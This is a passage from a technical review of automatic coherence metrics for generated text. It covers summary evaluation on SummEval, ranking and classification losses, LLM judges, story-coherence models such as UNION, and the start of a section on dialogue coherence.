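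Pishdad and colleagues attribute the drop to length. Their newspaper articles average about 30 sentences, so each half is still a coherent text of about 15 sentences, and the only break is between the halves. Most of the short windows that the Unified model scores therefore don't contain the break. A reader may consider the whole article incoherent because of that one break, but it has very little effect on the model's total.

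### From edited text to generated text

Edited human text can show whether a model reacts to a particular fault, because nothing else differs between the two versions. For the same reason, it can't show how much the fault affects the score when other things differ. If a model gives a text 2.31 and its negated copy 2.30, it passes the probe, and 100 such results would make a perfect score. But if two systems' summaries of an article typically differ by half a point because of their length or vocabulary, a penalty of 0.01 will almost never change which summary scores higher. Jwalapuram and colleagues report only how often the unedited text scored higher, not by how much. Anyone judging generated text would find it more useful to know the size of the drop compared with the ordinary spread of scores among coherent texts.

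The probes also don't measure how often generators make these mistakes. A language model may rarely write "6.7 wins" but often give a character one age at the start of a story and another at the end. Each probe changes a single sentence, and many of the errors can be detected from that sentence alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would detect a contradiction between two distant sentences that each make sense on their own.

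One of Pishdad and colleagues' tests does include machine-written sentences. HellaSwag consists of short descriptions of everyday activities, each with one genuine ending and three generated ones. The Unified model distinguished these texts from shuffled copies 84% of the time, but chose the genuine ending 34% of the time. Pishdad and colleagues take chance accuracy to be 25% because there are four endings, but the measure they describe compares the genuine ending with one wrong ending at a time, which would make chance 50%. If they used that measure here, the model preferred the machine-written ending about two times in three. Such a preference would be consistent with the model's tendency to score machine translations above human ones.

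## Summary scores within and across summarisation systems

A coherence model can correctly identify which of two summarisation systems produces more coherent summaries, yet fail to tell a single system's more coherent summaries from its less coherent ones. Steen and Markert measured these two abilities separately, using the expert ratings of 17 systems in SummEval. The best model they tested ranked the systems fairly well, but was only modestly better than guessing when comparing summaries from the same system. They also found that scores unrelated to coherence can rank the systems surprisingly well.

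### Four ways to count agreement

Suppose systems A and B each summarise the same three articles. Readers rate the summaries from 1 to 10, and a coherence model scores them from 0 to 1.

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, system A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Readers, system B | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Model, system A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Model, system B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

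System-level correlation uses only each system's average scores. A averages higher than B in both the readers' and the model's scores, and they are the only two systems, so Kendall's tau is 1.

Pairwise accuracy compares the two systems' summaries of the same article. The model always scores system A's summary higher. The readers agree on articles 1 and 2 but not on article 3, so accuracy is 67% and tau is 0.33.

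Summary-level correlation uses every pair of the six summaries, including pairs from different systems or articles. The model orders 10 of the 15 pairs correctly and 5 wrongly, so the correlation is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

Steen and Markert introduced intra-system correlation, which compares each summary only with others by the same system. The model orders two of A's three pairs correctly (tau 0.33) but only one of B's (tau −0.33), so the average is 0. On average, then, the model doesn't help in choosing between summaries by the same system, even though it ranks the systems perfectly.

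SummEval has 136 pairs of systems, 13,600 pairs of summaries of the same article, and about 1.44 million pairs of summaries in total. In fewer than 6% of the 1.44 million pairs, both summaries come from the same system, so even summary-level correlation is mostly based on comparisons between systems. Many of these comparisons are easy because the systems differ widely in quality.

Steen and Markert argue that intra-system correlation is closer to what a developer needs when a model has to pick the best of several candidate summaries from one system. It is an imperfect substitute for that task because the candidates would all summarise the same article. SummEval has only one summary per system for each article, so its intra-system pairs always involve two different articles.

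### What system identity alone can score

Steen and Markert then built scores that obviously cannot measure coherence. One counts the capital letters in a summary. Only three of the 17 systems produce any capitals, so the count mostly separates those three from the rest. Its system-level tau is 0.42, slightly above the 0.40 of CHRF, the best measure of coherence in the original SummEval study. Another score reaches a tau of 0.58 by giving 1 to every summary from the five systems built on pretrained transformers (BART, T5, GPT-2 and two versions of Pegasus) and 0 to all others.

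Ties inflate both figures. The transformer score distinguishes only 60 of the 136 pairs of systems, and a tau-b of 0.58 implies that it puts about 56 of those in the experts' order. When Steen and Markert broke the ties at random, tau fell to 0.37 for the transformer score and 0.23 for the capital-letter score. With only 17 systems, the 95% interval for purely random scores ran from −0.41 to 0.53, so a system-level tau of 0.4 is weak evidence that a score measures coherence. Within systems, the correlations for both artificial scores dropped to about zero (0.01 and −0.03).

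A third artificial score gives each summary the average expert rating of the system that wrote it. The score ranks the systems perfectly but contains no information about individual summaries. It reaches a pairwise accuracy of 73% and a summary-level tau of 0.39, with an intra-system tau of 0.

Jwalapuram and colleagues reported 67.19% accuracy for their contrastive model on SummEval, which looks less impressive beside that 73%, though the two figures are not quite comparable. They used 16 systems, and their 12,000 pairs include ones that the experts rated equally, which Steen and Markert seem to have left out. If a tenth of the pairs were tied, as Steen and Markert's figures roughly imply, and the model got half of those right by chance, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 69%, still below 73%.

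The contrastive model's accuracy is no higher than a score could reach without any ability to judge individual summaries. This doesn't show that the model merely recognises systems, since it wasn't given the experts' averages. An intra-system figure would help to settle this, but Jwalapuram and colleagues report only pairwise accuracy on this dataset.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* that the choice of comparison also changes which of 32 automatic measures look best. They repeatedly split the inputs of several datasets into two halves and ranked the measures on each half. With Kendall's tau as the coefficient, the two rankings agreed at 0.49 for system-level correlation, 0.62 for intra-system correlation and 0.75 when they pooled all the outputs. They favour pooling, partly for this stability. However, a stable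 result can still reflect a confounder, since even a count of capital letters would do about equally well on both halves.

### How the coherence measures did

Steen and Markert tested nine measures, several with more than one set of training data. The table below gives the main results as Kendall's tau, except where marked as a percentage. The last column is accuracy at telling CNN/DailyMail reference summaries from their shuffled copies.

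| Measure | System averages | Same article | All summaries | Within systems | Shuffled summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human expert | 0.91 | 77% | 0.81 | 0.75 | – |
| RoBERTa classifier, trained on summaries | 0.62 | 71% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 93% |
| RoBERTa classifier, trained on *Wall Street Journal* | 0.74 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 86% |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 69% | 0.32 | 0.17 | 90% |
| GRUEN | 0.72 | 63% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 50% |
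| SumQE | 0.51 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 71% |
| Graph model, trained on summaries | 0.37 | 55% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 84% |
| Unified model, trained on summaries | 0.13 | 53% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Neural entity grid, trained on summaries | −0.15 | 47% | −0.06 | −0.07 | 52% |

The strongest measure overall was a RoBERTa classifier that labels individual texts as shuffled or intact, the approach that Laban and colleagues had used on news articles. Steen and Markert trained it on CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, each with one shuffled copy. Three other measures correlate more highly with the system averages, but the 95% interval around the classifier's 0.62 runs from 0.30 to 0.86, so there is little evidence that they are better. The evidence for the classifier's lead within systems is somewhat stronger, although its interval (0.19 to 0.33) overlaps with those of the next-best measures. Its within-system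 tau of 0.26 would mean ordering 63% of the pairs correctly if there were no ties.

The result also seems to depend on details of training. The classifier that Laban and colleagues released scored close to random on SummEval. Steen and Markert started from the same pretrained network, trained it on the same newspaper corpus, and got a system-level tau of 0.74. They couldn't find out why the results differed, because the original training code was unavailable.

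SumQE was trained on human quality ratings of older summaries, but within systems it did no better than the classifiers trained on shuffled text. Training on human labels from another collection of summaries is therefore not an obvious way to improve performance within systems.

The human figure of 0.75 is probably too high. It comes from the expert who agreed least with the others, whose tau over all summaries was still 0.81. But *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of only 0.72 between one expert's coherence ratings and the average of the other two. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is normally higher than tau. The most likely explanation is that Steen and Markert compared the expert with an average that included the expert's own ratings. The experts' final ratings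 were also not fully independent, so a fair human ceiling within systems would be lower than 0.75, though probably still well above 0.26.

The entity-based models performed at or below chance, which Steen and Markert attribute to the summaries. In 18% of the SummEval summaries, no two sentences mention the same entity in matching words, compared with only 1.4% in the older DUC 2003 collection. The neural grid did well in Mohiuddin and colleagues' experiments on extractive summaries from DUC 2003, and that success evidently depended on the kind of summary.

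Steen and Markert also found a flaw in the neural grid's training code. In an intact document, the grid lists the entities roughly in the order the text mentions them, and the code kept that list unchanged when it shuffled the sentences. On short documents, a network could learn to detect the mismatch between the list and the shuffled text. Steen and Markert randomised the order of the list in their own experiments to remove this clue.

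### Bias towards particular systems

To test whether a measure favours one system's output, Steen and Markert divide the pairs of summaries from any two systems into consistent and inverted pairs. A pair is consistent if the system with the higher average also wrote the better summary, and inverted if the weaker system did. Systems A and B in the example above have seven consistent pairs and two inverted ones. The model gets all the consistent pairs right and both inverted pairs wrong. The number right minus the number wrong, divided by the total, is therefore 1 for the consistent pairs and −1 for the inverted ones, as expected from a model that always scores A's summaries above B's.

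A bias matrix shows these two values for every pair of systems. The systems run from best to worst along both axes, with the values for consistent pairs above the diagonal and those for inverted pairs below it. A somewhat lower value for inverted pairs does not prove bias, because the two summaries in such a pair tend to be closer in quality. A high value for consistent pairs and a strongly negative one for inverted pairs are much harder to explain without bias.

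BARTScore nearly always scores summaries written by BART higher than other systems' summaries, even where the experts disagree with that ranking. The score is the probability that a BART model, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, assigns to a summary given its article. The system under evaluation is built on the same model and tends to write text to which that model assigns high probability. BART was one of the better systems in SummEval, so this bias often produces correct rankings there, but it would produce wrong ones if BART were compared with a better system. When BART's summaries were compared only with each other, so that the bias could not help, BARTScore did significantly worse than the other leading measures.

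GRUEN also favours BART, although it doesn't use that model. It adds up three kinds of score:

- Grammaticality combines a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable sentences with the probability of the text under BERT.
- Redundancy is a fixed penalty for pairs of sentences that share too many words.
- Focus is the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences.

GRUEN's grammar classifier and redundancy penalty together have a system-level tau of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the full metric. Neither depends on sentence order, so GRUEN got 50.4% on shuffled summaries, the same as guessing. Its system-level correlation is probably high because the SummEval systems that produced ungrammatical or repetitive summaries also tended to produce less coherent ones.

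GRUEN's result within systems shows a limit of intra-system correlation. GRUEN can't distinguish an ordered summary from a scrambled one, yet its tau of 0.18 is about the same as BARTScore's and not far below the best classifier's. Intra-system correlation removes clues about which system wrote a summary, but not features such as bad grammar or repetition that vary from one summary to the next, and these alone could produce a tau of around 0.2. Doing well both within systems and on shuffled summaries is stronger evidence that a measure responds to how sentences connect. Of the measures tested, the RoBERTa classifier comes closest to doing both.

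### Why training by ranking transfers badly

The Unified model and the graph model recognise 80% and 84% of intact summaries when the alternative is a shuffled copy of the same summary, yet they are close to useless on SummEval. Steen and Markert suspect the ranking loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores of an original and its shuffled copy. Write s for the model's score, and add an amount c to the score of every text made from this document's sentences. The quantity that training tries to bring to zero or below becomes

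margin − [s(original) + c] + [s(copy) + c] = margin − s(original) + s(copy)

Because c cancels out, it can have any value, and a different one for every document, without changing the loss or the result of any shuffle test. If c were a tenth of a point per word, for example, a 70-word summary would start three points ahead of a 40-word summary, and nothing in training would correct this.

The contrastive loss that Jwalapuram and colleagues used also doesn't determine the constant, because adding c to all the scores multiplies every term of the fraction by the same number, which cancels. Their additional loss with the queue of stored vectors doesn't determine it either, because it compares the vectors of texts, not their coherence scores.

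A classifier must put all texts on one scale. It turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the text is intact, and the loss is −ln p for an intact text and −ln(1 − p) for a shuffled one. If an original scores 2 and its shuffled copy scores −2, the losses total 0.25. Adding 3 to both scores gives 5 and 1 and raises the total to 1.32, almost entirely because the shuffled copy is now classified as intact. Training therefore pushes the scores of all intact texts above zero and those of all shuffled texts below it, whatever the document.

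Steen and Markert couldn't check this explanation directly on SummEval, because the length of a summary there depends heavily on which system wrote it. Their evidence comes from the earlier test that compared intact summaries with shuffled versions of different ones. The classifier handled differences in length in that test, but neither ranking model did. Adding up window scores can't explain the Unified model's trouble there, because Steen and Markert averaged the scores instead, and going back to the sum didn't improve the results.

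Their experiment changed both the network and the loss, so the improvement may not come entirely from classification, which they call a direct fix. The classifier is built on RoBERTa-large, whereas the two ranking models use word vectors from ELMo, an older and weaker pretrained model. With XLNet, even Jwalapuram and colleagues' plain ranking model reached 65% on SummEval, not far below the classifier's 71%. A ranking loss does not guarantee that scores are comparable between documents, but the scores of a strong pretrained network evidently are to some extent. Training RoBERTa separately with each loss on the same summaries would show how much of the improvement comes from classification.

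The training labels for classification distinguish intact texts from shuffled ones but don't indicate which of two intact texts is more coherent. Summarisation systems don't shuffle their output, so a perfect shuffle classifier could label every summary in SummEval as intact. Any useful differences in its scores are a by-product of training, which may partly explain why the intra-system tau is only 0.26.

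### Language models as judges

Many researchers now give a large language model a definition of coherence and ask it for a rating, a method known as an LLM judge. An early study, *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), correlated ratings by ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the experts' separately for each of 12 SummEval systems. Agreement varied between systems and tended to be lower for the better ones. The drop may be partly statistical, since a good system's ratings cluster near the top of the scale and leave less variation to predict.

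Newer models do not clearly do better on the pooled figure. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models of 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 SummEval summaries. Their tau-b for coherence was 0.43 and 0.42, against 0.39 for the shuffle-trained classifier. The comparison is approximate because the 2026 study used 16 systems and the median expert rating. The artificial score made from system averages also reached 0.39, so we can't tell from these figures alone how well the two models distinguish summaries by the same system.

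Narayanan's study doesn't report an intra-system correlation either, but it has enough detail to estimate one. The judge was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and its coherence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.568 with the experts' average. Which system wrote a summary accounted for 38.1% of the variance in the judge's scores and 30.0% of the variance in the experts'. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between system averages and the correlation within systems:

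0.568 = √(0.381 × 0.300) × between + √(0.619 × 0.700) × within = 0.338 × between + 0.658 × within

The correlation within systems would be 0.35 if the judge's system averages matched the experts' perfectly, and 0.45 if they correlated at 0.8. For scores that follow a bell curve, these correspond to a tau of 0.23 and 0.30. The judge therefore probably scored summaries from the same system about as well as a RoBERTa classifier trained on shuffled summaries. Qwen2.5 is now an old model, and the best current models may do considerably better.

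This calculation depends on the experts' ratings. In SummEval's crowd ratings of coherence, the system accounted for 0.6% of the variance, no more than chance would produce, while the article accounted for 12.8%. A score that ranked the systems exactly as the experts do would have almost no advantage in predicting the crowd's ratings.

Current summaries also differ from those in SummEval, whose systems date from 2017 to 2019. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated human summaries of 48 documents alongside summaries by four large language models, and typically scored the models' summaries higher. When most summaries are good, there are fewer easy comparisons with poor systems, so the result depends more on distinctions like those that intra-system correlation tests.

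*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap for the general quality of chatbot answers. Across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, a judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice, partly because the judge gave equal scores in 67% of the comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

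## Generated stories: training on imitated machine errors

Language models seldom write sentences in random order or copy one from an unrelated document, so a coherence model trained on texts altered in these ways may learn little about the errors it later has to detect. Story-generation researchers therefore trained coherence models on texts that imitate real machine errors, such as repetition and contradiction. These models' scores agree moderately with readers' ratings. Much of the agreement seems to come from detecting repetition and distinguishing strong generators from weak ones, and the models remain poor at detecting errors of cause and time.

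### Copying the faults of story generators

In *UNION*, Guan and Huang (2020) studied the faults in 381 generated stories that readers had found unreasonable. The stories imitate ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. Seven people marked the faults in each one. They found conflicting logic in 67.5% of the stories, unrelated words or events in 56.2%, chaotic scenes in 50.4% and repeated plots in 44.1%. Three quarters had more than one of these faults.

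Guan and Huang then damaged human-written stories in four ways:

- Repetition repeats a phrase of up to four words, or a whole sentence.
- Substitution swaps 15% of the keywords for their opposites or for random words, or replaces a sentence with one from another story.
- Reordering shuffles the sentences.
- Negation adds or removes words such as "not".

One damaged story contains all four errors. In the original, Ken goes jogging on a cool morning, feels "good and energetic", decides to jog longer than usual and goes several extra miles. In the damaged copy, the weather is "crisp and cool and cool", Ken feels "bad and energetic", and the statement that he goes the extra miles is negated and moved before his decision to keep jogging.

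Half of the damaged stories have one kind of damage and the rest have two to four. Under Guan and Huang's settings, reordering should appear in about 63% of the damaged stories and repetition in about 29%, so the mixture only loosely matches the real errors.

Their model, also called UNION, uses the pretrained network BERT to classify a story as intact or damaged, which puts all stories on one scale. It also learns to restore the original wording. Seven readers judged whether each of 400 generated stories was reasonable, and UNION's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the share of readers who said yes. The correlation was also 0.37 on 200 longer stories based on WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts in LMvLM.

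Training on real machine output worked much worse. Guan and Huang trained another BERT classifier to tell human stories from stories by the generators in the test, and its scores correlated with readers' judgments at only 0.04 and 0.06. Such a classifier can learn to recognize a generator's style, which doesn't help much when machines wrote every story in the test. Imitated errors avoid this problem because a human still wrote most of the words in a damaged story.

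### Damaging the plot instead of the text

Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, objected that edits like those in the jogging story produce unnatural text. They damage a story's outline instead and have a language model write a new story from it:

1. They reduce a human story to an outline, which for short stories is a few keywords per sentence.
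2. They damage the outline in two to four ways. They repeat keywords, put opposites side by side, insert random material or reverse the logical order of events.
3. BART, which they had trained to turn outlines into stories, writes a story from the damaged outline.
4. In a stricter version, BART writes six stories, and the researchers keep the three that classifiers find hardest to tell from human writing.

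In one original story, Jenny goes fishing, catches nothing and goes home disappointed. UNION's method inserts a sentence about Jim's workout programme. In the version generated from a damaged outline, Tasha offers to buy Jenny some fish, and then "she" brings worms and a chair and decides to play with them. The sentences are grammatical and loosely connected, but the events make no sense.

For each of two collections, five people rated the plausibility of 300 stories. The table gives Spearman correlations with these ratings. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau. The classifier for the short stories is RoBERTa. The classifier for WritingPrompts is Longformer, which accepts longer texts.

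| Negatives used in training | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sentences replaced | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Keywords replaced | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's four kinds of damage | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged outlines | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged outlines, hardest stories kept | 0.56 | 0.74 |

On the short stories, the choice of network mattered more than the switch to outlines. The original UNION model, which Ghazarian and colleagues retrained on their data, reached only 0.22. RoBERTa reached 0.46 with the same kinds of damage, and damaged outlines added at most another 0.10.

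The larger gain on WritingPrompts may reflect an ability to recognise machine writing rather than coherence. A classifier could learn this in training because BART wrote all the negatives and people wrote all the intact stories. It would help in the test, where people wrote half of the 300 stories and GPT-2 wrote the other half. If readers rated every human story above every machine story, a score that only separated the two groups would have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with their ratings.

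Two other results fit this explanation. Leaving out any one of the four kinds of outline damage lowered the WritingPrompts correlation only from 0.71 to between 0.65 and 0.69, as might happen if the classifier relied on something common to all of BART's stories. The stricter version trained on short stories also reached 0.60 on WritingPrompts, higher than its 0.56 on short stories, which suggests that the WritingPrompts test was easy. Ghazarian and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on BART stories from undamaged outlines, which would show how much style contributes.

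Keywords seem to be a poor basis for scoring coherence, though they may be useful for writing damaged stories. In *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives*, Asnani and Badlani (2026) trained small neural networks to compare neighbouring sentences, either in full or reduced to a "skeleton" of key words. With full sentences, the network preferred the true next sentence to a random one 92.9% of the time, against 84.2% with skeletons. On shuffled stories, the figures were 69.6% and 62.9%. Asnani and Badlani blame errors in extracting the skeletons and the loss of word order. Skeletons may also drop words that help to connect sentences, such as "he" and "but". Asnani and Badlani did not compare the scores with human ratings.

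### Replacement sentences that half fit

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence about style with CoUDA, their model that combines shuffling with machine-written replacement sentences. They start from news and Wikipedia texts of two to five sentences. One example is missing its middle sentence. The first sentence is about Annecy, Munich and Pyeongchang competing to host the 2018 Winter Olympics, and the last is about the organisers having just received the applications.

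A sentence from another article, about South Koreans celebrating at a ski jump, is obviously out of place. A language model given the whole context writes that the three cities have submitted bids, which fits too well to be useful as a negative example. Given only the opening, it writes that a committee will meet on Wednesday to choose the host. This follows from the first sentence but fits poorly with the last, in which the applications have only just arrived. Zhu and colleagues also use another evaluation model to find and discard replacements that clash too obviously.

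The CoUDA paper does not include tests on stories. On SummEval, a version trained only on replacements written with the whole context had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with human ratings among summaries of the same article. Hiding half of the context when generating the replacements raised tau to 0.42. A machine wrote the replacements in both cases, so recognising machine style cannot explain the difference. The better version must have gained from negative examples that were less coherent.

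The kind of damage made a smaller difference once the labels were sound. Training on shuffled texts alone gave a tau of 0.43. Adding the partly fitting sentences raised it to 0.46, while adding intruders chosen by INSteD's method instead left it at 0.43. Shuffling alone still scored well above Jwalapuram and colleagues' ranking model (0.34). Most of CoUDA's lead over that model therefore seems to come from its classification training and scoring method, with a modest contribution from the imitated errors.

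### A larger test of story metrics

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared story metrics on 2,000 new machine-written stories, 1,000 for each collection. Two of the researchers had created UNION, so the team was not independent, although the data were. Five generators wrote the stories, and five crowd workers rated each story's overall quality on a five-point scale.

The rating method probably favoured UNION. The instructions told workers to deduct points for repetitive plots, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes, the same four faults that UNION's damaged training stories imitate. Each batch also contained a human story and a deliberately damaged one. The researchers discarded a worker's answers if the human story scored below four or the damaged one above two. This removed 39% of the rating batches for ROCStories and 75% for WritingPrompts. The remaining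 workers agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.77 for ROCStories and 0.71 for WritingPrompts.

Even so, UNION's correlation with the ratings was only 0.41 on ROCStories and 0.33 on WritingPrompts, though these were the best results of the metrics tested. Perplexity from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human stories, with its sign reversed so that a higher score is better, reached 0.28 and 0.30.

Guan and colleagues edited human-written stories to introduce one kind of error at a time, to see which errors the metrics detect. The table gives the correlation between each metric's scores and whether a story was intact.

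| Error | UNION, ROCStories | Perplexity, ROCStories | UNION, WritingPrompts | Perplexity, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sentences | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Repeated meaning | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Characters mixed up | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Common sense | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Contradiction | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Unrelated content | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
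| Cause and effect | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Order in time | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

UNION is much better than perplexity at detecting repetition. Over the other six kinds of error, their averages are nearly the same on ROCStories (0.23 and 0.24), and perplexity has the higher one on WritingPrompts (0.28 against 0.23). Although UNION was trained on altered negation and reordered sentences, it was weak at detecting contradictions in ROCStories and errors of cause and time in both collections. The contradiction figure for ROCStories is somewhat too low because only 11% of the stories in that test were intact. With equal numbers of intact and damaged stories, the same difference in scores would give about 0.27, which is still half the figure for repetition.

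UNION might have learned to detect clumsy editing rather than faulty logic. Guan and colleagues used a grammar classifier to remove ungrammatical stories from the tests, which would also remove many signs of editing. UNION was very sensitive to such surface signs. When they added typos to fewer than 2% of the words in human-written ROCStories, its scores correlated at 0.60 with whether a story was free of them. That is higher than for any of the incoherence errors, even though a reader can still follow a story with a typo.

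### Better agreement or only better detection?

Guan and Huang provide the strongest evidence that imitated errors improve overall agreement. They retrained UNION, leaving out one kind of damage at a time. Its correlation with readers on all 400 short stories fell from 0.37 to 0.23 without reordering, and to between 0.31 and 0.33 when any one of the other kinds was left out. Reordering helped even though UNION later proved poor at detecting errors in the order of events. It may have helped by giving the model examples in which every sentence is sound and only the connections between sentences are wrong.

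The gains also depended on the faults in the stories. Removing repetition from training lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.47 on a set of repetitive and reasonable stories, but raised it slightly on stories with unrelated events. Removing substitution did the most harm on stories with unrelated events, and removing reordering did the most harm on stories with conflicting logic. The exact figures are uncertain because each set contains only 42 to 80 stories, but the pattern is what training on specific faults should produce.

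Training on imitated errors gave UNION a clear advantage over perplexity when stories by weak and strong generators were mixed together, but almost none when comparing stories by the same generator. In the OpenMEVA data, UNION's correlations within single generators ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 on ROCStories, with an average of 0.19, and from 0.02 to 0.15 on WritingPrompts, with an average of 0.09. Perplexity averaged 0.17 on ROCStories and 0.11 on WritingPrompts.

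Another team's retest also gave mixed results. In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) scored 200 machine-written stories that people had rated for coherence. The model trained on damaged outlines had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for UNION. But perplexity correlated almost as strongly, at −0.70, so the stories evidently differed in ways that a score can detect without any training on errors. On another set of machine-written stories that people had rated by preference, the outline model's correlation was 0.16 and UNION's was −0.07.

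Chen and colleagues also paired human stories that had at least 50 upvotes on an online forum with stories that had none. UNION scored the popular story higher in 49% of pairs, and the outline model did so in 53%. A high score from these models therefore doesn't indicate that people will like a story. This is hardly a failure of coherence scoring, because most human stories are coherent and readers upvote them for other reasons.

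Together, the results suggest that training on imitated errors can improve a model's agreement with readers where those errors are common and vary from one generator to another. There is little evidence that this training teaches a model to judge connections between events more generally.

### Where readers say a story breaks

Researchers can ask readers to mark errors instead of guessing which ones matter. For *CoheSentia*, Aviya Maimon and Reut Tsarfaty had versions of GPT-3 write 500 stories averaging 6.5 sentences, and corrected the grammar and punctuation by hand so that raters would focus on coherence. At least two trained raters judged each story in two ways. In the holistic version, they read the whole story and scored it. In the incremental version, they saw one sentence at a time, decided whether it was coherent with what came before, chose reasons if it was not, and scored the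 story at the end. This produced judgements of about 3,500 sentences.

Three raters said that one of the stories, "The Unforgiving Road", went wrong in its last two sentences. Some of the sentences below are paraphrased.

| Sentence | What the raters marked |
|---|---|
| 1. "The unforgiving road led to nowhere." | No problem |
| 2. The road is long and winding and never ends. | No problem |
| 3. It has potholes and bumps and is always dusty. | No problem |
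| 4. The sun never shines on it, "and the wind always blew it away". | All three: the connection to earlier sentences makes no sense |
| 5. "He also felt angry all the time with his friend" and wants to get over it. | All three: someone new appears without introduction, and the sentence is irrelevant to the story so far |

Two raters gave the story a final score of 2 out of 5, and the third gave it 3. Sentence 5 reads as if it came from another story, so training on replaced sentences might help a model detect it. Sentence 4 stays on the subject, contains no repetition or reversed negation, and does not closely resemble any of UNION's four kinds of damage.

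Krippendorff's alpha for the overall scores was 0.66 with the holistic method and 0.86 with the incremental one. Careful reading may explain part of the increase, but the incremental procedure also pushes raters towards the same answer. Raters scored each story after counting its faults, and the number of reasons they had marked correlated at −0.89 with the final score. Weak stories also tended to get higher scores when raters went through them sentence by sentence. Higher agreement therefore does not prove that the incremental scores are closer to how people normally experience a text.

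Cohesion problems, such as an unexplained "he", were the most common and correlated most strongly with the final score (−0.81). The correlation was weaker for irrelevant sentences (−0.44). Raters also agreed less about relevance, perhaps because a willing reader can often imagine why a detail belongs in a story.

### Learning from readers' judgements

Models had trouble predicting these ratings even after training on them. Maimon and Tsarfaty fine-tuned several models, including BERT and GPT-3, and found that larger ones did only slightly better than smaller ones. GPT-3 had no clear advantage, although it had written the stories. GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, had an F1 of just 24% for the five-level holistic scores and 23% for the incremental ones, but 72% for deciding whether a single sentence was coherent with the text before it. (Explicit ratings by other language models can also be insensitive.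 In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), four of six models rated coherent stories less than one point above incoherent ones on a seven-point scale.)

Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, did better by giving a model explicit information about the links between sentences. Their program connects two sentences if both mention the same thing, as in the old entity grid, or if a parser finds a relation such as cause or contrast between them. Another network combines these links with sentence representations from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1.

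On *CoheSentia*, this model was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the same design using only the text. Entities alone gave 65.8% and relations alone 66.7%, so each seems to help. Liu and Strube merged the five score levels into three to reduce the imbalance between them, which made the task easier than predicting the original scores. More than half of the stories have the top score, so a model that always answered "high" would exceed 50%. When they described the links in a prompt, without training Llama on the ratings, accuracy was 53.8%, little better than always answering "high".

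*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) directly compares training on artificial damage with training on readers' marks, using long machine-written summaries of books and films. Crowd workers marked errors in 150 summaries, and models trained on these marks were better at finding errors than models trained on artificially damaged texts. Some of that advantage probably comes from training and testing on the same kind of summaries, but the marked errors also differed from the artificial ones. The most common were characters who appear without introduction, references to events the summary has not mentioned, and abrupt changes of scene. Goyal and colleagues found almost none of these in the GPT-3 stories they examined, where the main fault was repetition. Imitated errors designed for one kind of generated text can therefore miss most of the errors in another.

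## Dialogue: choosing the next utterance and rating whole conversations

A conversation has at least two participants, and none of them controls what the others will say. Dialogue can therefore be coherent despite things that would be faults in an article, and it can have faults that an article could hardly contain. Coherence models retrained to pick the true next utterance did badly at the task. When models were retrained to recognise damaged conversations, their scores agreed moderately with human ratings on a small dataset that includes conversations between people, but only weakly on a larger one where every conversation involves a chatbot.

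### What coherence asks of a conversation

Each reply has to fit what came before. The annotation guidelines in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) define a reply as irrelevant if it abandons the current discussion or jumps abruptly to a new one, except for short reactions. "Oh, nice" is a good reply in a conversation, though it would confuse readers as a sentence in an article.

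Many replies can fit the same remark equally well. If Marta mentions that her grandfather's clock works again, a friend could ask who repaired it, say that the striking would drive her mad, or talk about a clock of her own. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) calls this the one-to-many problem and gives it as a reason that comparing a reply with a single reference reply works poorly.

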